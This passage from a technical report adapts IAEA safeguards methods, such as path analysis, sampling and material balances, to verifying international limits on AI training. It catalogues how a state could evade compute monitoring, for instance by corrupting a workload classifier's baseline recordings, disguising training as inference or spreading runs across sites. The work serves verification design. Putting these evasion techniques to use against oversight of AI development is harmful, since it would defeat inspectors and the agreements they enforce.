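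A program finds the routes by depth-first search. It follows edges from the origin until it reaches weapon-usable material and records the route. It then goes back to the most recent node with an untried edge and continues until it has tried every edge. This graph has four ways to get spent fuel and two ways to reprocess it, which makes eight ways to reach separated plutonium. Diverting or importing separated plutonium adds two more, for a total of ten. Each of the ten can continue to metal by either of two edges, which makes 20 routes, and diverting or importing the metal directly brings the total to 22.

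Now suppose that the state has a declared reactor and a store of spent fuel, but no declared plutonium or processing plant. Analysts remove both edges for misuse of a processing plant and the edges for diversion of separated plutonium and of metal. Six routes remain. Four begin with spent fuel and go through secret reprocessing and secret conversion. The other two begin with imported plutonium, one as metal and one in a form that the state must convert in secret. The glossary's example drops out because it needs a declared reprocessing plant.

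Removing an edge by mistake can leave real routes off the list. If the analysts also ruled out a secret reprocessing plant, four of the six routes would disappear, and the inspectorate would have no reason to look for one. The IAEA's five-year test carries this risk because it lets analysts exclude a secret plant they think the state could not complete in time. The test keeps the list manageable, but it relies on the most uncertain estimates in the analysis.

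Listner and colleagues keep every technically plausible route in the results, including slow and expensive ones, because a state may prefer a difficult route if inspectors neglect it. They then weigh the routes and model the state's and the inspectorate's choices as a game.

*Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)* (Miller, Schaffer and colleagues, 2018) describes prototype software from Los Alamos National Laboratory that also represents the fuel cycle as a graph based on the physical model. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) developed the IAEA's own tool, described in *PATHFINDER*, so that evaluation groups would carry out the analysis in a standard way.

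### Why the analysis leaves intent out

Acquisition path analysis leaves out a state's intentions partly because inspectors cannot measure them, whereas they can establish whether the state has a reactor. Intentions may also change with a new government. If analysts had removed a route because the current leaders seemed trustworthy, safeguards would still not cover that route after the leaders changed.

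Fairness is another reason. Listner and colleagues aim for "differentiation without discrimination", meaning that inspections may differ between states, but only because of facts that anyone could check by the same procedure. Two states with the same facilities and skills should get the same list of routes, whatever their politics. Listing a route is then not an accusation, which makes it easier for a state to accept inspections based on it.

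Leaving intent out means the IAEA spends effort on states with no interest in nuclear weapons. It can reduce that effort by considering objective factors specific to each state, such as technical capabilities, but not by guessing a state's plans.

The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis for states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. For states with narrower agreements, it uses diversion path analysis. These states are India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on particular facilities and material, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which offer some of their civilian facilities for inspection. Diversion path analysis lists the ways a state could divert safeguarded material or misuse safeguarded facilities and, for nuclear-weapon states, the ways it could withdraw material from safeguards without notice. The list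 would not include a secret enrichment plant, because these agreements do not forbid one.

The same choice arises with AI. A regulator that monitors 20,000 listed chips under an agreement with a cloud company needs only a diversion path analysis of those chips. But if a state promises not to train any model above a certain size, inspectors must consider every way it could train one, including on chips they have never seen. A classifier on the listed chips could be enough to verify the company's promise, but it would cover only some of the ways the state could break its own.

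### Trying the method on arms control

In November 2014, a group of European safeguards specialists tried the method on a hypothetical treaty to limit nuclear warheads, in an exercise at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. Researchers from Jülich helped to develop the work. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) describes a scenario in which two states had agreed to cap their total stocks of warheads and to deploy no more than 500 each. Both kept a complete weapons industry, from the production of material to deployment on several kinds of missile or aircraft. The participants had to find ways for one of the states to cheat, and then consider what inspectors would need to detect.

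In one example, the state loaded declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, which raised the number deployed from 500 to 660. It did not build or hide anything in advance, and both the warheads and the aircraft were legal until the state put them together. To represent such routes, the graph needed nodes for a weapon's status, such as "in reserve" or "deployed", as well as for forms of material.

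The participants could not apply the method properly without an equivalent of the significant quantity. One extra warhead among 500 might make no military difference, but finding it could be a sign of larger-scale cheating. Allen and colleagues therefore suggested that a treaty might need two quantities, one for detection and a larger one for when cheating would threaten the other side's security.

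Speed was also a poor guide to which routes a state would prefer. In some situations a cheater would want to deploy many weapons in a few days, and in others it would rather build a hidden stock over several years. The participants could not calculate detection probabilities because the imaginary treaty specified no inspection measures, but they could still use the routes to identify where measures would help most. They gave priority to making sure undeclared warheads could not be fitted to delivery systems, since many routes would have to pass through that step.

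This was a discussion among experts and did not test whether real inspectors would catch a cheater. It is mainly useful as evidence that the method can be adapted to a state that already has the forbidden technology and uses it legally every day. Allen and colleagues warned that permitted activity in such a state can hide cheating, and that a violation may take very little time. Both warnings apply to AI. A company that runs a large inference service already has the chips, staff and software for a forbidden training run, and may need only to change what the chips are doing.

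### A graph of routes to covert training

The graph below is new and is not IAEA practice or a published result. It applies the four types of edge to a state that has promised not to train models above an agreed limit. The state starts with monitored chips and permitted models. Every route ends with a forbidden model, which is one trained with at least as much computing as the reference violation.

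| Step | Type of edge | Can a workload classifier observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on monitored chips under a permitted label, such as inference | Misuse | Yes |
| Remove chips from monitoring | Diversion | No, though the sensor may register that the chips have gone |
| Buy chips abroad without declaring them | Undeclared import | No |
| Make chips in a secret plant | Clandestine processing | No |
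| Train on hidden chips in a secret data centre | Clandestine processing | No |
| Train on rented chips abroad | Undeclared import | Only if those chips have monitors too |
| Obtain a model's weights abroad | Undeclared import | No, but it can observe further training on monitored chips |

Nuclear routes follow only the material from start to finish. Covert training needs both chips and weights, so each way of getting computing power appears twice on the list, once for training from scratch and once for further training of a model from abroad.

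The state can get the computing power in five ways. It can misuse monitored chips, rent chips abroad, or set up a secret data centre with chips it has diverted, bought or made. Each way has two starting points, which makes ten routes. The eleventh route is to obtain a finished model that already exceeds the limit, which requires no training.

A classifier on the state's declared chips can observe two of these eleven routes. If foreign cloud companies also use classifiers and share the results with the inspectorate, the number rises to four. The other seven routes need different methods, however accurate the classifier becomes. The count does not measure risk, because the two routes through monitored chips may be the cheapest and quickest, and a state may have most of its chips under monitoring. But a test showing that a classifier catches every disguised run on monitored chips would establish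 only that the misuse edge is closed, and a state that knows this has more reason to use the other edges.

Published lists of violations cover parts of this graph. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres, and assesses ten ways of detecting one or both. A state that acquires a finished model from abroad commits neither.

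Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine how cloud customers could rearrange their work to avoid regulation. They identify three strategies: splitting a run into successive jobs that each stay below the reporting threshold, spreading it across several accounts or providers at the same time, and disguising it as something else. They argue that cloud companies could detect all three by identifying their customers and reporting large jobs to a central body. Their analysis assumes that fewer than ten providers can support the largest training runs. The breakdown is useful for two edges, the misuse of monitored chips and the rental of chips abroad, but it doesn't cover a secret data centre.

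The graph method also has a weakness when a state spreads a run across providers. It searches for one path at a time, but a cheating state could follow several at once. For example, the state might split a run of 10²⁵ FLOP equally among five sites, with 2×10²⁴ at each. Classifiers that detect only runs of 5×10²⁴ FLOP or more would miss all five parts, even though the whole run is twice that threshold. The inspectorate must either combine evidence from different sites or require each classifier to detect a fraction of the reference violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives distributed training as one reason inspectors cannot simply exempt data centres that are too small for a large run.

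### Detecting the steps that a classifier cannot observe

An inventory, supported by cameras or automatic location tracking, is the obvious safeguard against chips leaving a monitored site. Baker and colleagues propose cameras partly to prevent chips from being removed. They also suggest borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its declared design, so that a state cannot put a second cluster in a concealed room of a declared data centre.

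Wasil and colleagues suggest using customs records and financial intelligence to find secret chip purchases, and satellite images, heat measurements and whistleblowers to find secret data centres. They also describe how a state could evade each method. It could buy through shell companies, use older chips, put its data centre underground or build it inside a power station, where heavy electrical equipment attracts no attention.

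Smaller sites are harder to find by satellite but create other risks for the cheater. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that financial and procurement intelligence is well suited to detecting them, and that inspecting one site can expose the rest of the network. Because some distributed training methods can continue after losing a site, it recommends inspecting several at once. It concedes that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

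For chips rented abroad, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities. This works only where the provider's own government enforces the rule.

Weights are the hardest item to track. A state can copy them in minutes, and if the model's developer has published them, the download is legal and gives inspectors nothing to detect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that inspectors match every publicly available model to a training run that special hardware has verified. A published model without a matching run would be evidence of a violation. The check would not cover a model that a government keeps for its own use, and the paper acknowledges that states might continue to race in secret.

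An inspectorate for AI would also need something like the physical model, with rated indicators for each step. The rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for in a facility's electricity use would probably be a weak indicator of training in Renda and colleagues' sense, because some permitted work also produces it and a cheater may be able to train without it. A weak indicator can still be useful alongside others. But if the rhythm is the only evidence available for an edge, the test suite should include both permitted work that produces it and hidden training that does not.

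The list of routes would need to be revised more often than the nuclear one. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would fall about 180-fold in five years, the period that the IAEA uses to decide which routes are plausible. A hidden cluster that is far too small for a dangerous model today could become large enough within that period. Before excluding a route because the state has too few chips, analysts should therefore compare its chips with the computing that a dangerous model is likely to need at the end of the five years.

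### Ways of hiding each step

A state can also choose how to hide the steps along its route. The IAEA's glossary calls actions taken to hide them concealment methods and gives six examples. Concealment may begin before the state removes any material and continue long afterwards. The right-hand column of the table adds possible counterparts for AI.

| Concealment method | Nuclear example | Counterpart for AI training |
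|---|---|---|
| Tampering with monitoring | Interfere with cameras, seals or accounting | Interfere with sensors or alter their readings |
| Falsifying records | Overstate shipments or understate production | Declare training as permitted work, or corrupt the recordings that define permitted work |
| Hiding a loss in measurement error | Take material from a plant that processes powder or liquid, where small discrepancies are normal | Mix a small amount of training into a large amount of permitted work |
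| Borrowing | Bring in material from another facility during an inspection | Bring in chips from another site during an inspection |
| Substitution | Replace fuel assemblies with dummies | Replace chips with less capable ones, or imitate the signal of the declared work |
| Obstruction | Keep inspectors away from the evidence | Delay inspectors or interrupt the sensor's recording |

Pairing the 11 routes with the six methods gives 66 combinations, but many make no sense. For example, a secret data centre has no inspection sensor to tamper with and no inventory to borrow chips for. Its owner would use the more general deceptions that Renda and colleagues describe, such as placing a plant inside another secure facility or inventing a legitimate purpose for it.

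A state could use any of the six methods on either of the two routes through monitored chips, but the methods require different tests. Mixing in small amounts of training and imitating the declared work both change the signal that the classifier receives, so testers can include them as evasion families. Borrowed chips and delayed inspectors are problems for the inspection procedure, and testers cannot use power recordings to establish whether the procedure would handle them. For tampering, testers can give the classifier altered readings, but they also need engineers to attack the sensor itself.

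False records matter especially for detectors that depend on the operator's declaration. Kimpson tested this with his GPU current monitor. With complete and honest recordings of the declared work, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference. When he made the recordings incomplete or corrupt, the monitor could fail in two ways, which he calls loud and silent.

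When Kimpson left idle periods out of all the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. This loud failure is a nuisance, but a verifier would soon realise that something was wrong. A smaller omission caused the silent failure. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set its alarm threshold. When idle periods appeared only in the second set, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and there were no false alarms on declared work to warn the verifier.

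An operator could also deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while the verifier makes the threshold recordings. In Kimpson's experiment, when only about 5% of these recordings contained training, detection of one kind of hidden run fell to zero.

Verifiers can check a monitor by giving it a sample of known training, but undisguised training may not reveal every failure. It revealed the failure caused by the missing idle periods, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of the sample instead of 100%. But with the deliberate corruption, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training while missing the hidden run completely. A verifier who suspects false records therefore needs to include disguised training in the check.

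## Testing for diversion all at once and in small amounts

A state that wants 8 kg of plutonium can empty four containers in one night or remove a few grams at a time for a year. The IAEA uses the term "abrupt diversion" for the removal of a significant quantity in a single action. A smaller removal may also count as abrupt if it is a large part of the declared stock. Protracted diversion is a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period, the time between two complete inventories.

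The IAEA has changed the boundary between abrupt and protracted diversion. In its 2001 glossary, it treated a diversion as abrupt if it took less than a material balance period, which included a state removing 1 kg a day for eight days. Under the 2022 wording, this looks more like protracted diversion, although the state would have all 8 kg long before the next complete inventory. Inspectors have to cover these intermediate speeds too, whichever term applies.

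### Checking a sample of items

To catch abrupt diversion in time, inspectors visit between the complete inventories and check that the items on the operator's list are still there and still contain what the list states. They rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample as

n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items and β the chance of a miss that the inspectors will accept. The number d is the fewest items the state would have to falsify to obtain the goal quantity, assuming that it empties each one.

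If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the items, they miss any one falsified item with a probability of about 1 − n/N, and all d of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting the second probability equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. It closely approximates the exact calculation for sampling in which no item is checked twice.

If a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, the state must empty four to obtain 8 kg, so d is 4. Inspectors need to check 88 cans for a 90% chance of selecting at least one emptied can, 32 for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. The IAEA calls these probabilities its high, medium and low verification levels.

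A modest detection probability can be enough when inspectors return often. If the state leaves the four empty cans in place, quarterly inspections at 50% give a combined 94% chance of detection by the end of the year. But each inspection has only a 50% chance of detecting the diversion, which gives little assurance if the state needs less than three months to make a weapon.

The state can make the loss harder to detect in each can by spreading it over more cans. If it takes half the contents of eight cans, inspectors need to check only 51 cans for a 90% chance of detection, but their instrument must be able to distinguish a half-full can from a full one. If it takes 40 g from every can, checking any can could reveal the loss, but only with a measurement precise enough to detect a 2% shortfall. The IAEA therefore plans for gross, partial and bias defects (items with most, some or very little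 of their material missing) and divides the sample among quick and precise methods.

The formula also assumes that checking a falsified item always exposes it. If the instrument detects an emptied can only half the time, and each result is independent of the others, the 88 checks give a detection probability of about 63% instead of 90%.

Random sampling works only if the operator cannot prepare for it. The IAEA inspects fuel fabrication plants at short notice on random dates. The operator submits its operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, before it knows when inspectors will arrive, so it cannot adjust the figures to suit the visit. The IAEA can also inspect several facilities at once, which stops a state from showing the same material to inspectors twice.

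### Balancing the books of a processing plant

A plant that dissolves spent fuel or presses powder into pellets has much of its material in tanks and pipes, where inspectors cannot count it. For these plants the main test is the material balance. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE,

where PB is the measured inventory at the beginning of the period, X everything added, Y everything removed and PE the measured inventory at the end. The sum in brackets is what the books show. If a plant starts with 500 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 570 kg, then its MUF is 30 kg.

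In a plant that handles only intact items, MUF should be zero, and any other result must be investigated. In a processing plant it is almost never zero, because every term contains measurement error. The standard deviation of the combined error, σMUF, shows how far MUF typically is from zero when nobody has taken any material. The IAEA's reference values for this uncertainty, based on operating experience up to the 1970s, are 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants, 1% for plutonium reprocessing plants and 25% for separate waste stores.

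The significance test assumes that no material is missing and raises an alarm if MUF is too large for measurement error to be a likely explanation. For a test for losses only, with a 5% false-alarm probability, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations.

If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1%, σMUF is 80 kg and the threshold is 132 kg, more than sixteen significant quantities.

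| Loss over the year | Detection with 5% false alarms | Detection with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 6% | 1% |
| 80 kg | 26% | 9% |
| 234 kg | 90% | 73% |
| 289 kg | 98% | 90% |

For a loss of 8 kg, the test is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing were missing. Detecting 8 kg with 90% probability would require a σMUF of 2.7 kg, so the measurements would have to be about thirty times more accurate. The last column shows how much harder detection becomes when the false-alarm probability is lowered. In 2001 the IAEA usually set that probability at 5% or less.

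Cochran estimated that a state with a plant of this size could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection. The table supports this estimate. Even if a state took 8 kg every month for a year, the annual test, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have only a one-in-three chance of raising an alarm. The state would then have 96 kg, enough for twelve weapons by the IAEA's reckoning.

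This assumes that the operator's figures are honest and that the state relies on measurement error to hide the loss. The state could instead record the missing plutonium as still present, which would leave MUF close to zero. Inspectors therefore measure some containers themselves and recalculate the balance with their own results. They must also check the entries for waste and other losses, because an operator could invent discarded material to bring MUF back to a value that wouldn't raise suspicion.

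### More frequent balances and running totals

One remedy is to close the material balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator continuously updates detailed inventory records and shares them with the IAEA, so inspectors do not have to wait for the annual inventory. If the material inside equipment cannot be measured, the operator estimates the amount and states the uncertainty.

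Frequent balances help much more against sudden losses than against slow ones. Suppose the whole 80 kg uncertainty comes from independent random errors, spread evenly over twelve months. Each monthly balance then has a standard deviation of 23 kg. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the year, each monthly test needs a false-alarm probability of about 0.4% and a threshold of 61 kg.

| How the state takes 80 kg | One annual test | Twelve monthly tests |
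|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 26% | 80% |
| An equal amount every month | 26% | 11% |

Twelve separate monthly tests are worse at detecting slow diversion than one annual test, because each measures only one month's small loss and leaves out earlier losses. The IAEA therefore also tracks trends and sums MUF over several balance periods.

A sequential test does this systematically by updating a running score after each balance and raising an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The IAEA's glossary does not name a specific sequential test, but a common one in industrial quality control is the cumulative sum, or Page's test. After each balance, the inspector adds the new MUF to the score, subtracts a fixed allowance and resets the score to zero if it is negative. With an allowance of 5 kg, monthly results of 12, 3 and 14 kg produce scores of 7, 5 and 14. Small losses accumulate, while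 the allowance keeps ordinary errors from building up indefinitely.

No sequential test can remove an error that stays the same from month to month. If a plant's instruments overstate every delivery by half a per cent, each balance will show a loss, and more balances will make the false loss look more certain. Inspectors can measure known standards and correct the instruments, but some bias always remains. A state could keep its monthly removals small enough to be mistaken for that bias.

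Containment and surveillance (seals, cameras and radiation monitors at exits) provide evidence that does not depend on the accuracy of the accounts. A seal on a measured container saves inspectors from measuring it again, and a monitor at a doorway can detect material leaving that the accounts list as still inside. Unlike the balance, these devices can reveal that someone opened a container or passed through a door, but not necessarily how much material is missing. Seals also break by accident. The IAEA resolves such cases by measuring the material, so the limits of measurement apply again wherever the material is loose.

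### Sampling servers and hours

The calculations from here on extend the two nuclear tests to computing and have no standing in IAEA practice.

Suppose a site has 10,000 servers of eight chips each. If 100 servers are secretly training a model, inspectors need 228 random checks for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them. If only ten are, inspectors need 2,057. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 100 servers would take about a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and ten would take about a year to complete one of 10²⁴. Lowering an agreement's limit on training compute tenfold can therefore require about nine times as many checks.

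Unlike a can of plutonium, a server may be training a model today and serving customers tomorrow, so inspectors should sample server-hours, choosing both the server and the time at random. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses about 1% of this site's annual capacity, whether it occupies 100 servers all year or all 10,000 for 3.6 days. In both cases, about 230 random checks spread over the year give a 90% chance that at least one falls on the run. A cheater therefore gains little against random checks by stretching the run over more time on fewer chips.

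Catching a run in its first third, so that there is time to respond, takes about 690 checks a year because the target is only a third as large. For the 3.6-day burst, inspectors would have just over a day to detect the run and about two and a half days to respond.

The operator must also be unable to pause the training when a check begins. Sensors could record every server continuously and lock the recordings, and inspectors could choose afterwards which recordings to examine, as with the mailbox at a fuel plant. This would preserve the evidence, but a delay of weeks before the examination would use up the time available to respond.

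A classifier could examine every recording instead of a sample, but this would produce many false alarms. With five-minute windows and a false-alarm probability of 1% per window, 10,000 servers would produce 28,800 false alarms a day. Sampling remains useful for the more demanding checks that follow, such as rerunning part of a declared job on a trusted computer.

The assumption about identification needs more care here than in the plutonium store. Suppose the classifier recognises disguised training half the time, and its mistakes on different servers are independent. The 228 checks then have about a 68% chance of detecting the training. But a cheater will probably use the same disguise everywhere. If that disguise always defeats the classifier, even checking all 10,000 servers will detect nothing, because a larger sample raises the chance of selecting a server used for the training but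 doesn't make the classifier better at recognising it.

### Balancing a year of computing

The counterpart to a material balance would compare the computing that a site could have done with the computing it can account for. Baker and colleagues outline several ways to do this with power meters and other external sensors. One is to count the hours for which the chips were active and subtract the hours that the declared work should have taken:

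hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work.

If 100,000 chips each perform 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they complete about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP a year. If inspectors could measure this total with a standard deviation of 1%, that would be about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP uses. With a 5% false alarm rate, the annual test would have about a 20% chance of detecting such a run. The chance would reach 90% only for a hidden run of about 3.7×10²⁵ FLOP or more. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be 6%, the same as for 8 kg diverted from the plutonium plant.

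An accuracy of 1% is also optimistic. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. Throughput can vary even within a single well-managed job. It changed by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3, which Baker and colleagues cite as an example of how environmental temperature affects chips.

Suppose an operator reports that its 100,000 chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, when the same work could have run at 40%. Over a year, the difference is about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, enough for about thirty runs of 10²⁵ FLOP each. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume declared work ran efficiently, so a quarter of the chip-hours in this example would need another explanation. This prevents a cheater from hiding computation by reporting low efficiency, but it also produces false alarms for an honest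 operator with slow software. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the efficiency that operators can achieve in practice and offering technical help to those who fall short.

The operator can also overstate the work it declares. It could declare a job more times than it ran it, include calculations in the submitted program that the chips never performed, or declare inference whose results it could predict with less computation. These correspond to the invented waste in a plutonium plant. Baker and colleagues consider the calculations that were never performed the hardest of the three to rule out.

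Sequential tests carry over more easily, because a classifier already produces a series of scores. Suppose hidden training raises the average score by 2% of a window's standard deviation throughout a 289-day run, which contains about 83,000 five-minute windows. The increase would be too small to notice in one window, but if the errors are independent, the total over the run would be almost six standard deviations above normal.

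An honest operator could produce the same excess if its permitted work scored 2% of a standard deviation above the recordings used to set the baseline, perhaps because of a software update or a hot summer. Accumulating more data makes a test more sensitive to small mistakes in the baseline as well as to small violations.

### What remains to be measured afterwards

Plutonium is a stock that stays in the plant until somebody moves it, apart from slow radioactive decay and processing losses. When a balance looks wrong, inspectors can ask the operator to clean out the equipment and measure what is there. A new inventory also becomes the starting point for the next balance, so an error in last year's records need not persist.

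Computing time is a flow, so an idle hour on a chip leaves nothing for inspectors to measure a month later. Neither does an hour of secret training, if the operator deletes the records and moves the model elsewhere. The balance for computing therefore has no equivalent of the beginning and ending physical inventories, PB and PE. It has only an estimate of what the chips could have done and a claim about what they did. Both must come from evidence collected at the time, because inspectors cannot fill a gap in the sensor record later.

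The chips are a stock that inspectors can recount, but a recount confirms the site's capacity, not how it was used. Trained weights also persist, but finding no copy on site doesn't show that no model was trained there.

Rerunning declared work comes closest to a recount. If inspectors repeat a random part of a job and get the same result, they have good evidence that the declared calculation is genuine, but they learn nothing directly about the hours the operator reported as idle. The saved weights that Shavit (2023) proposed would go further by turning part of the flow into a stock, since each chip would hold a lasting sample of what it was doing at certain moments. A power meter or telemetry log provides a similar record only if the operator cannot alter it, and only to the extent that the signal distinguishes training from other work.

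Nuclear inspectors also know much more about their errors. The IAEA keeps estimates of measurement uncertainty for particular facilities, materials and methods, often derived from years of comparing operators' values with its own. No comparable history exists for estimates of computing use, so the 1% in the calculation above is an assumption that would have to be justified before a real accounting system could use it.

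### The fast and slow cases a test suite needs

The table lists fast and slow tests for a reference violation of 10²⁵ FLOP at the site with 10,000 servers. Each test uses about the same amount of computing, 1% of the site's annual capacity.

| Test case | How the run uses the site | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-site burst | All servers for 3.6 days | The alarm must come within about a day |
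| Fixed block | The same 100 servers for a year | 99% of the site is compliant |
| Rotation | 100 servers at a time, changing daily | No server trains for more than about four days in the year |
| Repeated bursts | 1,000 servers, in twelve bursts of three days | A running score may fall back to zero between bursts |
| Thin mixture | 1% of every server's work, all year | Each window contains almost no evidence |

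The burst corresponds to abrupt diversion, and testers should judge the classifier by the time it takes to raise the first valid alarm. For the fixed block and the rotation, they should score the site as well as the individual servers, since a classifier that starts afresh on each server could miss a run that moves between them. The repeated bursts test whether a sequential method retains evidence for long enough. A cheater who knows the allowance in Page's test could space the bursts so that the score falls to zero before the next one.

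The thin mixture is the nearest equivalent of taking 40 g from every can, but it may be impractical for training because thousands of servers would have to exchange results while spending nearly all their time on other work. Testers should use the thinnest mixture that still lets a run finish before the deadline, even if it is far above 1%.

The slow cases also need a long compliant record to set their thresholds. A few days of permitted work may be enough to estimate how often a single window gives a false alarm, but that is too short to measure how far a score will drift over a year of software updates, new customers and changing temperatures. For the fixed block and the thin mixture, that drift determines how small a violation the classifier can detect.

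## Ranking the routes and setting a detection target for each

An inspectorate with a limited budget cannot watch every step of every route equally closely. Before planning visits and measurements, it has to decide how likely it must be to detect each step, and how quickly. The IAEA does this by setting technical objectives and giving each one a performance target.

### From objectives to inspections

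A technical objective is something the IAEA wants to detect, such as the diversion of spent fuel from a reactor's storage pond. The performance target is how well the IAEA must be able to detect it. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives the example of a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Planners then choose safeguards measures and decide how often (frequency) and how thoroughly (intensity) inspectors carry them out. For fresh reactor fuel, the intensity might be a count of all the items plus enough measurements for a 50% chance of detecting a gross defect.

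The detection probability and the time limit together determine how much work inspectors must do. In the store of 200 cans, a state must empty four to obtain 8 kg of plutonium. If the target is a 50% chance of detection within three months, inspectors who come once a quarter need to measure 32 cans. If they come every month, each visit needs only a 21% chance, or 12 cans, because three visits together reach the target. The total number of measurements is similar, but monthly inspectors travel three times as often and may find the loss two months earlier. A target of 50% within one month would require measuring 32 cans at every monthly visit.

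Objectives differ in priority. Cooley and Moran explain in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards* that a lower priority can mean a lower detection probability or a longer time limit. The IAEA might give spent fuel a lower priority in a state where it has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In a state able to build a gas centrifuge plant, it might give a higher priority to detecting the production or import of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

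If a state cannot accommodate one measure, such as remote data transmission, the IAEA looks for another that meets the same detection target. Poor cooperation does not change the IAEA's priorities, though inspectors may have to do more work to achieve them.

### The levels in use and the worst case

The IAEA's high, medium and low detection levels are 90%, 50% and 20%. According to Geist (2017), in the Los Alamos National Laboratory training course *IAEA Sampling Plan*, the high level applies to plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and the medium level to low enriched, natural and depleted uranium. The low level applies to checks of seals on these uranium types. Geist adds that the Safeguards Criteria define other cases. All three levels apply only to checks on declared material.

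*Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) describes how the IAEA calculates detection probability for a group of similar items. Inspectors treat an item as defective if its measured content is more than three standard deviations below the declared content. If the instrument's standard deviation is 15%, the measured shortfall must exceed 45%. The detection probability does not change steadily as a state spreads the loss over more items, so the IAEA calculates it for many possible numbers of falsified items and reports the lowest result.

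Even this can be too optimistic if the state takes material from several groups. Bevill and colleagues describe a synthetic but realistic large enrichment plant where inspectors measure 44 of 500 cylinders of low enriched uranium. Each cylinder contains 60 kg of uranium-235, and a significant quantity is 75 kg. A state using only these cylinders must therefore falsify at least two. If it falsifies exactly two, inspectors have about a 17% chance of measuring at least one of them.

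The state can do better by nearly emptying one enriched cylinder and taking the remaining fifth of a significant quantity from depleted uranium. The chance of detection is then 8.8% for the first theft and 2.6% for the second, or 11.2% overall. Inspectors usually plan each group's sample separately, to detect the loss of a full significant quantity from that group alone, so their plans do not cover a theft split between groups.

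Some researchers have tried to calculate suitable detection levels from facts about the state. Kneale and Li (2024), in *Summary of the 16th Applied Antineutrino Physics Workshop 2023*, report a Georgia Tech group's method for reactor monitors that detect antineutrinos, which are particles emitted by a working reactor. The method combines the state-specific factors that the IAEA considers, such as technical capabilities and the type of safeguards agreement, using weights chosen by the user. The group found that the resulting level could change drastically with the circumstances, including the reactor's design. Cooley and Moran had also considered scoring these factors numerically, but concluded that a state's general characteristics could not be meaningfully quantified.

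### Path coverage goals and Pathfinder

Vincze and colleagues described Pathfinder, the IAEA's path analysis tool, in May 2026. An evaluation group first uses it to analyse the routes open to a state. The group then applies the IAEA's acquisition path coverage goals, which concern whole routes, and assigns performance targets to individual steps so that the targets together meet the route's goal. Finally, Pathfinder gives the minimum frequency and intensity of the safeguards measures needed to meet each target.

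Planners can often meet a coverage goal in more than one way. Suppose the goal is a 90% chance of detecting a three-step route, and detection at each step is independent. Inspectors could achieve a 90% chance of detection at one step and ignore the other two, 80% at one step and 50% at another, or about 54% at each of the three. The cheapest option depends on how much it costs to monitor each step.

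Detecting a step shared by several routes is especially useful. In the earlier example of a state with a reactor but no declared processing plant, five of the six remaining routes included secret conversion of plutonium to metal. Any chance of detecting that step counts towards the goal for all five. But conversion is the last step and takes place in a hidden plant, so inspectors would have little time to act even if they detected it.

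Pathfinder is part of the State-level safeguards approach Improvement Project, which the IAEA started to make its plans for different states more consistent. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022) lists the ability to derive frequencies and intensities from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities among the agency's 15 most urgent needs for outside support.

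The next edition, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), no longer lists that need. It still includes requests for help with path analysis and with statistical methods for assessing the detection probability, timeliness and deterrence that inspections achieve. An inspectorate can therefore have a standard procedure for setting targets before it has a good way to check whether it meets them.

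In *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level*, three US officials, Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019), argued that performance targets must both guide the planning of inspections and let others judge the results, which requires genuine measures of effectiveness. A target that counts only visits would not meet this standard unless somebody knew how much each visit contributed to detection.

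### Grading the routes

Pathfinder applies goals that the IAEA has already chosen. Analysts can also use the model developed at Forschungszentrum Jülich to work out how high a target needs to be. Listner and colleagues begin by grading every edge in the graph on technical difficulty, time and cost, each from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive). An edge's weight is the mean of its three grades, and a route's length is the sum of the weights along it. The table gives an example with invented grades.

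| Step | Difficulty | Time | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert declared spent fuel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Reprocess it in a declared plant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
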